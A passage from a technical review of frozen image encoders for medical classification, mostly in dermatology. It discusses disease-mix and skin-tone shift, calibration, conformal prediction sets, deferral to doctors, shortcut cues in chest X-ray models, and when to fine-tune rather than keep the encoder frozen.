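Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of narrow pretraining. Sağlam and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and continued its training without labels on 121,186 images from the ISIC archive, 93% of them dermoscopic. The average macro-F1 of a linear probe over eight tests rose from 0.556 to 0.637. With probes trained on all the labels, their encoder also scored highest on two of the three tests that used ordinary photographs. Training on narrow data therefore did not damage the features for nearby tasks, perhaps because the training objective did not push the network to keep only the differences between diagnoses. But the tests covered the same sorts of lesion as the pretraining data, with some images from the same collections, and none included rashes.

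Gröger and colleagues did test larger distribution shifts. They trained a small vision transformer without labels on 242,039 skin images, about half from Swiss hospitals and most of the rest dermoscopic, and compared it with the same architecture trained on ImageNet with labels. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for nearest-neighbour classification on the frozen features. The PASSION dataset contains photographs of patients with dark skin in sub-Saharan Africa, and the task was to distinguish four common childhood conditions.

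| Encoder | HAM10000 | Fitzpatrick17k, detailed | PASSION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, ImageNet | 34.6 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Small transformer, skin images | 46.3 | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| MONET | 43.4 | 51.1 | 63.5 |

Skin pretraining helped greatly on moles, somewhat on the atlas photographs and not at all on PASSION. With a linear probe, it scored 52.0% on PASSION against 58.0% for ImageNet pretraining, although several probes in this study seem to have trained badly. This pattern fits the idea that specialisation helps less as the target images differ more from the pretraining images. MONET's high score on PASSION suggests that the benefit can persist, but MONET is also about 60 times the size of the small transformer, so its dermatology training may not be the reason.

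The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's, which is that a hospital that wants to classify rashes should avoid an encoder trained only to diagnose skin cancer. On SCIN, the broad dermatology encoders outperform DINOv3 by 0.03 to 0.05 with the full probe and by 0.07 to 0.09 with ten labels per category.

### Disease mix and skin tone

Kunwor and colleagues also argue that a change in diseases hurts a classifier more than a change in skin tone. The cancer encoder's balanced accuracy fell by 0.41 from its home task to SCIN, while the skin-tone gaps on DDI were between 0.10 and 0.18.

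The drop to SCIN reflects changes in disease, camera and classes, as well as less reliable labels. On SCIN itself, the cancer encoder scores only 0.15 below DermLIP, a difference about the same size as the skin-tone gaps.

The skin-tone gaps are uncertain too. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, point out that the difference between the best and worst group is above zero even when a model works equally well for all of them. Each skin-tone group in Kunwor and colleagues' test set had only 55 to 77 images, and about a quarter of the lesions in DDI are malignant. With 17 malignant and 48 benign images and a true accuracy of 70% on both, the standard error of a group's balanced accuracy is

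½ √(0.7 × 0.3 / 17 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 48) = 0.065

If an encoder performed equally well on all three groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would still average 1.69 standard errors, or 0.11, by chance, and would exceed 0.21 about one time in twenty. All four observed gaps are below 0.21. Their confidence intervals exclude zero, but this is not evidence of a real difference, because a best-minus-worst gap can never be negative. The worst group also differed between encoders. It was the lightest for the cancer encoder and the darkest for DINOv3. The data are compatible with no effect of skin tone and with a substantial one.

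Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on disease mix in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, a teledermatology study at Google and Stanford. They took a classifier already trained on 41,290 cases and tested it on about 2,300 new ones from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The classifier ranks 419 conditions using up to six photographs and the patient's answers to questions about medical history and symptoms. A case counts as correct if the dermatologists' first diagnosis is among the classifier's top three.

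On the Stanford cases, accuracy was 73.6% for photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% for those taken by patients, compared with 82.6% on held-out cases from the classifier's original sources. Infections were more common at Stanford, while eczema, acne and moles were more common in the original data. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the Stanford cases to match the original mix of conditions, accuracy rose to 83.6% for clinicians' photographs, closing the whole gap, and to 79.1% for patients' photographs.

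The reverse test gives a smaller effect. Resampling the original cases to match the Stanford mix lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 78.9%, which is less than half of the gap. The matching may have been too coarse, since the described method uses only 11 broad categories, and diagnoses within a category can still differ. The disease mix clearly matters, but its exact share of the gap is uncertain.

Rikhye and colleagues found no association between errors and age, sex or skin type. This result is weak evidence about dark skin, because only 63 of the 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type had type V or VI, the two darkest.

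This study concerns deployment shift, whereas the SCIN probes mainly test pretraining mismatch. Rikhye and colleagues added Stanford cases to the training data, mostly of conditions that were rare in the original collection. Retraining only the last layer, with the encoder frozen, raised accuracy from 72.6% to 84.8% on clinicians' photographs and from 69.7% to 83.4% on patients' photographs. Retraining the whole network gave 83.7% and 80.2%, but only 74.2% and 77.1% when the Stanford cases were chosen at random. The frozen encoder's features evidently already separated many of the conditions that the old head got wrong. On SCIN, by contrast, a new head on the cancer encoder did little better than guessing.

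Skin tone strongly affects frozen features. Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Derm Foundation's features for pairs of DDI images. The average similarity was 0.55 for two benign lesions on light skin (types I and II), 0.50 for a benign and a malignant lesion both on light skin, and 0.37 for two benign lesions, one on light skin and one on dark skin (types V and VI). A change of skin tone therefore altered the features more than a change from benign to malignant, probably because healthy skin covers much of a typical photograph.

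A head can find a smaller difference in diagnosis despite a large difference in skin tone, as it can with two independent properties in one feature list. But it can fail if it is trained on one range of skin tones and tested on another. Xu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on the same features. The table gives AUROC for separating malignant from benign lesions. Where the training and test groups are the same, the figure comes from cross-validation, so the test images were not used for training.

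| Training images | Tested on types I–II | Tested on types III–IV | Tested on types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Types III–IV | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Types V–VI | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Heads transfer well between light and medium skin but lose 0.10 to 0.14 when transferred to or from the darkest group. Each group has only about 200 images, of which 48 to 74 are malignant, so each number is rough, but all four comparisons involving the darkest group show a drop. This is consistent with Groh and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell steadily on darker skin when training used only the two lightest types.

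A drop in AUROC and a badly placed cut-off need different remedies. In chest X-ray tests of 117 classifiers on frozen encoders, Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between race groups within either of two hospitals. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. This can happen when all groups share a cut-off but one group's scores run higher, and a hospital can address it by adjusting the cut-off. In Xu and colleagues' test, the head trained on dark skin caught only 27% of the malignant lesions on light skin, and part of that failure may come from the cut-off. But the head also ranked the lesions less accurately, and adjusting the cut-off cannot fix that.

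Training the head on images of dark skin can correct its poor performance on them. With about 165 training images of dark skin, the head reached an AUROC of 0.82 on other images of dark skin, as good as the results for lighter groups. *DermINO* (2025) also reports stable performance across all six skin types for its own dermatology encoder on Fitzpatrick17k. A hospital whose patients have darker skin than those in its training set should therefore label some photographs of these patients before it looks for another encoder.

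## Confidence, error detection and handing cases to a human

A hospital that has chosen an encoder and trained a head on its own patients' images still has to decide which predictions to act on. If the head gives a mole a 95% chance of being harmless, a doctor may send the patient home. At 55%, the doctor will probably want a biopsy. Both decisions depend on the probabilities being roughly right.

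### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time on images where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the test images into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |accₘ − confₘ|

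Here n is the number of test images, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those the classifier gets right, and confₘ is its average confidence on them.

Suppose there are 100 images and two bins. In one bin, 60 images have an average confidence of 90%, and the classifier gets 48 of them right, or 80%. In the other, 40 images have an average confidence of 60%, and it gets 26 right, or 65%. Then

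ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. The classifier is overconfident in one bin and slightly underconfident in the other. Average confidence minus overall accuracy would be only 4 points, because the two errors partly cancel.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. One that labels every HAM10000 image a nevus with 67% confidence has an ECE of about zero but detects no melanomas. Small test sets also inflate measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 20 images in a bin at 70% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 8 points between its accuracy and its confidence.

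Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The head computes a score s_k for each class, and the hospital divides all the scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(s_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(s_j / T)

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probability of the first class is 88%. Dividing both scores by a temperature of T = 2 lowers it to 73%. The hospital chooses T to minimise the log loss on labelled images it did not use for training. Dividing by T keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted diagnosis never changes.

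### Calibration with different encoders

In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, Huang and Razavian (2026) trained linear probes on frozen encoders for nine collections of retinal photographs, tissue images and chest X-rays. Two encoders, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k labels, were general-purpose. BiomedCLIP covers many kinds of medical image. The rest were specific to one field. RETFound, for the retina, comes in two versions pretrained by different self-supervised methods. CTransPath and UNI are for pathology, and MRM and RAD-DINO are for chest X-rays. The table gives ECE in percentage points before any correction.

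| Collection | ImageNet | DINOv2 | BiomedCLIP | Encoders for the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 4 classes | 7.5 | 15.4 | 8.4 | RETFound-MAE 4.4, RETFound-DINOv2 8.6 |
| IDRiD, diabetic eye disease | 11.5 | 9.4 | 10.2 | RETFound-MAE 4.8, RETFound-DINOv2 8.8 |
| APTOS, diabetic eye disease | 12.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 | RETFound-MAE 7.6, RETFound-DINOv2 2.0 |
| CRC100K, bowel tissue | 19.9 | 6.2 | 10.2 | CTransPath 3.0, UNI 3.2 |
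| TCGA, cancer types | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | CTransPath 1.4, UNI 7.0 |
| BraTS-Path, brain tumour tissue | 13.8 | 2.1 | 4.3 | CTransPath 7.9, UNI 1.6 |
| RSNA, pneumonia | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | MRM 2.1, RAD-DINO 1.3 |
| POLCOVID, COVID and pneumonia | 22.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | MRM 7.2, RAD-DINO 3.4 |
| COVID-Rad, lung infections | 7.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 | MRM 6.7, RAD-DINO 1.5 |

A field-specific encoder has the lowest calibration error on seven of the nine collections, and BiomedCLIP has the lowest on the other two. Field-specific encoders are better calibrated than DINOv2 in 15 of 18 comparisons. The three exceptions are UNI on TCGA, CTransPath on BraTS-Path and MRM on POLCOVID, where DINOv2 is better by a large margin. Because of the first two, DINOv2's average error over the three pathology collections, 3.2 points, is lower than that of either pathology encoder.

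Huang and Razavian suggest that the pathology exceptions come from a mismatch between the pretraining and target images. UNI's results on TCGA are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because its probe had the highest balanced accuracy by 8 points and the lowest log loss. The features evidently suited the task, so the poor calibration may have come from how the probe fitted them.

Temperature scaling reduced the differences. The next table averages ECE over the six pathology and X-ray collections.

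| Encoder | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Encoders for the field | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The paper concludes that recalibration does not close the gap between encoders. This is true for the ImageNet encoder. Scaling shrinks its gap by more than half, but its error is still about twice as high as the others'. DINOv2, however, was only slightly worse than the field's own encoders before scaling. The clearest difference in this study is therefore between the ImageNet encoder and all the others, and it could be due to that encoder's supervised training as much as to the images it was trained on.

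The averages leave out the retina collections because their results after scaling look wrong. DINOv2's AUROC on APTOS falls from 90.4% to 60.1%, far more than dividing the scores by a constant could plausibly cause. A more likely explanation is that the probe was retrained and failed to fit. Two of the retina collections had fewer than 340 training images each. If their test sets were similarly small, chance could account for several points of ECE.

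Differences in accuracy partly explain the differences in calibration. On CRC100K and the three X-ray collections, encoders with higher balanced accuracy generally had lower calibration error, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 across the five encoders. On TCGA and BraTS-Path, the correlations were −0.1 and 0.2. The ImageNet encoder, DINOv2 and CTransPath had accuracies within half a point of one another on BraTS-Path, but their calibration errors were 13.8, 2.1 and 7.9. RETFound-MAE was the best calibrated on the four-class retina collection despite having the lowest AUROC. A hospital can't infer calibration from accuracy or from the encoder's pretraining data, so it has to measure calibration separately.

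Huang and Razavian also tried label smoothing, which trains the probe on slightly uncertain labels, such as 95% for the correct class instead of 100%. It often worsened the calibration of probes that were already well calibrated. UNI's calibration error on CRC100K rose from 3.2 to 8.0, probably because the probe became underconfident.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, and has 99 labelled images that it did not use to train the head. For each image it computes

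a(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

where y is the correct diagnosis. It sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every diagnosis whose own value of a is at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. For n images and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the value with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

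The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its value for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the images does not change their joint probability. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct diagnosis.

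This argument does not require accurate probabilities or good features. A frozen encoder processes the 99 images and the new one in the same way, so pretraining mismatch alone cannot break the guarantee, though it can make the sets larger.

In the earlier worked example, a texture t is +1 or −1 and there is one noisy feature for it. With a cut-off that gives 90% coverage, the prediction set contains both labels for about 14% of images if the feature is strong (84% accuracy) and 76% if it is weak (54% accuracy). A doctor learns nothing about the texture from a set that contains both labels.

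Huang and Razavian's results fit this account. Coverage reached the target with every encoder, even those badly matched to the images. UNI and RAD-DINO gave much smaller sets than the other encoders, while RETFound gave only slightly smaller ones in most cases. More accurate probes tended to have smaller sets.

Better calibration did not shrink the sets. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change them, because it keeps the values of a in the same order and the cut-off moves with them. With more classes, it can change which diagnoses are included, but Huang and Razavian saw no consistent improvement. Smaller sets require better features or a better head.

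### How deployment shift breaks coverage

The guarantee no longer applies if the new images come from a different source. Suppose the hospital with the strong texture feature buys a new camera that lowers the feature by 1 on every image. With the same encoder, head and cut-off, coverage falls to 61% for images with t = +1 and rises to 99% for those with t = −1, an average of 80%. The hospital could restore 90% coverage by recomputing the cut-off on labelled images from the new camera, but the prediction sets would be larger than before unless it also retrained the head.

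The failure is worse when a disease is missing from the head's labels. HAM10000 has no eczema label, so a head trained on it has zero coverage for patients with eczema at any cut-off.

Even without a shift, the guarantee applies to all patients together, not to each diagnosis separately. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, applied the dermatology encoder Derm Foundation to photographs of the inside of the mouth. They froze the encoder, trained a small neural network on its features, and used 300 images to set a cut-off for 80% coverage. The 600 test images showed benign lesions, cancers, or disorders that can become cancerous.

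Overall coverage was 84.0%, above the 80% target. It was 83.8% for benign lesions and 87.8% for potentially malignant disorders, but only 44.1% for cancers. The sets left out the correct label for 19 of the 34 cancers. With so few cancers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%, still well below the target. Cancers made up only 6% of the test images, so they had little effect on the average.

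A change in the mix of diseases can lower overall coverage. If half of a clinic's patients had cancer and coverage for each type of lesion stayed the same, overall coverage would fall from 84% to about 65%.

The low coverage for cancer may not come from using a skin encoder on mouth photographs. Ghosh and colleagues did not test an encoder pretrained on such photographs, and the network was trained on few cancers. On dermoscopic images, which better match its pretraining, the same encoder gave 89.9% coverage overall but only 68.2% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth. MedSigLIP's features gave 58.8% coverage for mouth cancer, but this differs from the skin encoder's result by only five patients.

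Cancer coverage appeared to rise to 76.2% when Ghosh and colleagues added 750 synthetic cancer images to the training data. They also moved 50 real cancers into the test set, so the cancer coverage figures before and after come from different patients. Benign coverage fell to 67.2% in the same experiment.

A more direct fix is to compute a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only calibration images with that diagnosis. Coverage then meets the target for each diagnosis, even if some become more or less common, as long as the images of each one still look the same. But the hospital needs enough labelled examples of every rare disease, and the prediction sets usually become larger.

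When a set contains several diagnoses, someone also has to choose between them. Ghosh and colleagues tried an automatic rule for images that their network classified as potentially malignant. If a modified version of the set also contained another label, the rule chose the most probable alternative. With this rule, the network identified 69 of 84 cancers instead of 54, but it made 17 more errors on the potentially malignant disorders. That may be worthwhile in screening, but the rule discards the uncertainty that a doctor could have used.

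### Confidence on degraded images

The most detailed evidence on calibration under deployment shift comes from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 encoders: eight pretrained on images of the Earth, seven on natural images, and one with untrained filters. They trained linear probes on clean images from four collections and tested them on images with simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

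On clean images, the two groups of pretrained encoders had almost the same accuracy and calibration. Encoders pretrained on images of the Earth averaged 84.7% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.4 points, while those pretrained on natural images averaged 83.9% and 3.8 points. The untrained encoder had a similar ECE of 3.9 points but only 73.9% accuracy, so weak features don't necessarily produce badly calibrated probabilities.

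Under medium-strength clouds, average accuracy fell to 34%, but confidence did not fall nearly as much. Calibration error rose to 40.0 points for the Earth encoders and 24.1 for the natural-image encoders. The Earth encoders had the larger error in all 15 combinations of corruption and strength. The 16 encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under these clouds (Kendall's τ of 0.07).

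Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the Earth encoders' probes made more confident mistakes because the encoders' features changed less when the images were corrupted. Accuracy still fell, but a probe can only lower its confidence if the features change. On a measure of similarity between clean and corrupted features, where 1 means that the images keep the same arrangement, the Earth encoders scored about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the natural-image encoders. The features of one Earth encoder, Panopticon, also changed little, but it made the fewest confident mistakes, so stable features alone do not cause overconfidence.

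The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method. Natural-image pretraining often includes random blur and colour changes, which may have prepared those encoders for the corruptions. The study therefore does not show that domain-specific pretraining causes overconfidence, and its results are not direct evidence about medical images. Many of the corruptions were also extreme. Under medium-strength motion blur, accuracy was still 66%, and 13 of the 16 encoders had an ECE below 20 points.

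Correcting confidence with clean images has limits. Lehmann and colleagues chose T on 400 clean images, as a hospital would before deployment, and this left the Earth encoders' error under clouds essentially unchanged at 40.3 points. Averaging five separately trained probes helped somewhat under moderate cloud. A Gaussian-process head, which averages over many plausible classifiers, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but raised it from 3.6 to 10.8 points on clean images.

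Lehmann and colleagues found that removing the 10% of images with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on clean data. This gain shrank to nothing as the images became more corrupted, because many of the remaining errors were made with high confidence. A hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor could therefore miss failures caused by a new camera. It needs some way to detect the change, such as labelling a sample of new images each month or checking whether their features have shifted.

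### Other warning signs

One alternative to confidence is to check whether the classifier gives the same answer for different parts of an image. *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cuts each chest X-ray into four quadrants and a central square, enlarges each piece, and averages the five predictions. Its warning score is the difference between this average and the prediction for the whole image. Computing the score requires six passes through the network and no labels.

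One study tested a failure-detection score with linear probes on the frozen CLIP and BiomedCLIP encoders, using X-rays labelled for 14 findings. An image counted as a failure if the squared error of its predicted probabilities was in the worst quarter. The score separated failures from other images with an AUROC of 0.825 for CLIP and 0.899 for BiomedCLIP. Using low confidence to detect failures gave AUROCs of only 0.095 and 0.206, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

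Those low figures seem to come from defining confidence as the highest probability of any finding, which is a poor measure of certainty in a task with several possible findings. A plainly healthy X-ray has low probabilities for all 14 findings, so it counts as unconfident even though the prediction is right. Reversing the measure would raise its AUROC to 0.905 for CLIP and 0.794 for BiomedCLIP, and the comparison between crops would then beat it only for BiomedCLIP. In the discordance study described earlier, where a head made one yes-or-no prediction at a time, ordinary confidence detected errors well.

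Mahbub and colleagues found that comparing crops was less dependable for small lesions such as nodules. With a fine-tuned DenseNet-121, the rank correlation between the score and the size of the error fell from 0.52 on X-rays from the original source to 0.03 on a very different collection, where a hospital would most need the score to work.

A different approach is to flag images that lie far from the training data in feature space. For an image x and a class c, the Mahalanobis distance is

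D(x, c) = √[(g(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_c)]

where μ_c is the average feature list of the class and Σ is the covariance of the features. The distance counts a given change as larger if the training images rarely vary in that direction. If an image is far from every class, the hospital can send it to a doctor without using the head's answer. This could catch the eczema photograph that reaches a mole classifier.

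In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) pretrained encoders on one of 11 medical collections and used this distance to recognise images from the other ten. Average AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across eight self-supervised methods with a ResNet-50. Most of these tests are easier than the hospital's because they involve telling, say, chest X-rays from blood cells.

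Starting the medical pretraining from ImageNet weights had mixed effects. It helped on small collections, including one of skin lesions, but with four of the methods a ResNet-50 did better when it started from random weights. The variety of the pretraining images had a clearer effect. Pretraining on a mixture of CT, tissue images and chest X-rays improved detection for almost every pair of collections, while a mixture of three CT collections generally made it worse. Bundele and colleagues did not test encoders that had never trained on medical images, so their results do not show how well an unfamiliar rash could be detected using DINOv3's features.

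### Shortcuts in a chest X-ray encoder

A prediction can also be confident because of a misleading cue, such as the chest drains in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains are part of the treatment, so a head that relies on them would miss patients who have not yet been treated. Pretraining on chest X-rays does not prevent this, because those images also show drains in patients with collapsed lungs.

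Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for shortcut cues in MedCLIP, an image-text encoder pretrained on chest X-rays (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, 2026). They froze its ResNet-50 and trained 17 linear probes at different depths. The final probe detected collapsed lungs in the ChestX-ray14 collection with an AUROC of 0.839. It did slightly better on patients with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812).

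The evidence that the probe used drains is suggestive at best. Among X-rays that showed no collapsed lung, confidence in the last few blocks was higher for patients with drains. This would fit earlier work with artificial cues, which found that cues covering a small part of the image appear in late layers. But Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as distance from 50%, which does not show whether the drain pushed the prediction towards "collapsed" or away from it. Some drain labels were also wrong, as three of five images they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

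A second collection, PadChest, gives a stronger hint of a shortcut, this time based on the make of scanner. Of the 248 training images with a collapsed lung, 219 came from Philips machines, although the two makes supplied about equal numbers of images. The AUROC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on the other make's, but 0.875 on all images together. A probe that gives higher scores to Philips images would produce this pattern, because it could rank a Philips image of a collapsed lung above a healthy image from the other make without detecting the collapse. The other make's test images include only four collapsed lungs, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

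The probes were poorly calibrated on both collections and generally overconfident. On ChestX-ray14, the poor calibration may come from how Pedersen and colleagues trained the probes rather than from MedCLIP's features. Healthy X-rays had an average confidence below 0.25, so their average probability of a collapsed lung must have been at least 25%, although only about 10% of all test patients had one. A correction such as temperature scaling might improve these probabilities, but it would not remove any reliance on drains or scanners. To find a shortcut, the hospital has to test the head on patients for whom the cue is misleading, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain.

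### Deciding when to defer

In the simplest way of sharing work, the system hands over every case below a fixed confidence. Learning to defer also takes the doctor's ability into account. If y is the correct diagnosis and m is the doctor's answer, the ideal rule is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

The left side is the doctor's chance of being right on this image, and the right side is the classifier's. If the classifier is 70% sure and the doctor is right on 60% of such images, the system keeps the case despite the classifier's modest confidence.

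Estimating the doctor's chance of being right is the hard part. One established method adds "defer" as an extra output next to the diagnoses and trains them all together. If the extra output has probability q, then in theory the doctor's chance of being right is q / (1 − q). Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that this exceeds 1 whenever q is above one half. On CIFAR-10, this happened for 39.4% of test images.

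An alternative method uses a separate yes-or-no output for each diagnosis and another for whether the doctor will be right. With a simulated expert on CIFAR-10, it cut the calibration error of the expert's estimated accuracy from 7.6 to 3.0 points, even with the older method's estimates capped at 1. On HAM10000, it reduced the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the expert's errors from 26.7 to 8.0, and the classifier and expert together were about as accurate as with the other methods.

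The expert in the HAM10000 test was another neural network with 74% accuracy, which also received patient information. The classifier was a fine-tuned ResNet-34. Verma and Nalisnick did not compare encoders or freeze one, so their results show that the method of estimating the expert's accuracy matters, but they do not show how much the features matter.

There is a good reason to expect the features to matter. A hospital rarely has a doctor's answer to the same image twice, so it has to estimate the doctor's ability from similar past cases. A simple estimate is

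chance of being right = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if the doctor was right on past case i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is larger for cases whose features are closer to those of the new image. If the encoder places unrelated conditions close together, the estimate averages over cases on which the doctor's ability differs.

Suppose one doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of eczema cases and 60% of ringworm cases, and a colleague has the reverse accuracies. If the features separate the two conditions, the system can send each patient to the better doctor, and 95% get the right diagnosis. If the features don't distinguish them at all and both conditions are equally common, the system has no basis for choosing between the doctors, and 77.5% of patients get the right diagnosis.

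With only one doctor, the effect is less certain because the same weak features also make the classifier worse. A calibrated classifier would then have low confidence and defer more often, which might be the right decision. The harm is greatest when the classifier is overconfident, or when how well the doctor performs depends on a detail that the features have lost.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, built a system that relies on similarity in this way to predict whether an expert will be right. It compares the frozen features of a new image with those of the expert's past cases and gives more weight to the relevant ones. In the hardest setting, on CIFAR-10, it had only 20 labelled cases per expert. With more cases, its deferral performance quickly approached that of a system trained on all the experts' answers.

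Ramgolam and colleagues tested the features under favourable conditions. They first trained the encoder on labels from the same collection, so its features already separated the classes. On CIFAR-10, their artificial experts were always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so knowing the class was enough to predict whether the expert would be right. They did not vary the encoder or use medical images, so the experiment shows that frozen features can support deferral but not what happens when the features fit the task badly.

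A hospital can test this by holding back some images that its doctors have already diagnosed and comparing each doctor's estimated accuracy with their actual accuracy on each condition. If the estimates are too high for ringworm and too low for eczema, the system is treating the two as the same kind of case.

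## When to keep the encoder frozen and when to retrain it

If an encoder's features don't distinguish eczema from ringworm, a hospital can fine-tune the encoder on its own images. This usually raises accuracy on images like its training images, but it can lower accuracy on images from another clinic or camera. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained this drop in accuracy and made the best-known case for freezing the encoder in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

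### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues analyse a network with a linear encoder and a linear head. The encoder is a matrix B that turns an image x into k features Bx, and the prediction is v · Bx, where v is the head. For a training image with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

−2 (y − v · Bx) v xᵀ

Each training step therefore adds a multiple of v xᵀ to B. If a direction u is at right angles to every training image x, then xᵀu = 0 and Bu never changes, so fine-tuning changes the features only along directions present in the training images. The head adjusts to these new features and no longer fits the unchanged features in other directions. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

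Suppose the severity of a rash is c + t, where c measures redness and t measures scaling. The encoder outputs a single feature, b₁c + b₂t, and pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the feature equals the severity. In the hospital's training images, t is always 0. The head is a single weight v that starts at 0.

A linear probe learns v = 1 and predicts c + t, which is right for every patient. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together but cannot change b₂. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1, at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The model then fits the training images perfectly, but it predicts c + 0.79t for a new patient, which gives scaling 21% too little weight. If v starts at 2 instead, it ends at 1.82, and scaling gets almost twice its proper weight.

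If v starts at 1, the error is already zero, so nothing changes. This suggests a two-stage method, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT: the hospital first trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the whole network from there.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the error of ordinary fine-tuning on shifted images, L_new:

√L_new ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here w is the correct linear function, and σ measures how much the new images vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ is small when the encoder's features depend heavily on directions missing from the training images. φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and ε is an upper limit on the error in the pretrained features. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it.

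With perfect features, ε is 0, and both a linear probe and LP-FT have no error on shifted images, while fine-tuning always has some. Kumar and colleagues could not prove that LP-FT is safe when the features are imperfect. Once ε exceeds the first term in the brackets, the theorem no longer guarantees that fine-tuning does any harm.

### Tests of probing before fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings. None of the images were medical. The table gives average accuracy.

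| Method | Images like the training images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, and its lead averaged 7 points across all ten. Most of that lead came from the sketch task and two sets of unusual ImageNet pictures, where it led by 18 to 24 points. Over the other seven shifts, its lead averaged only 1.2 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets built to resemble the training data closely.

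The evidence for the mechanism is also mixed. In a test on animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images will move more, but the difference was small, so the features of shifted images evidently change too in a real network. LP-FT moved both by only about 0.001, which supports the idea that a good starting head protects the features.

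Later results vary. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared network without pooling their data. In that setting, LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning) consistently beat the other fine-tuning methods and distorted the features less.

*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning with little data often lowers accuracy, even after training a linear probe first (LP-FT), but some of its own results show gains. With 2% of the training data from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, LP-FT scored 34.8% on an OpenCLIP encoder, compared with 21.0% for the probe alone. With DINOv2, the scores were 46.8% and 45.2%.

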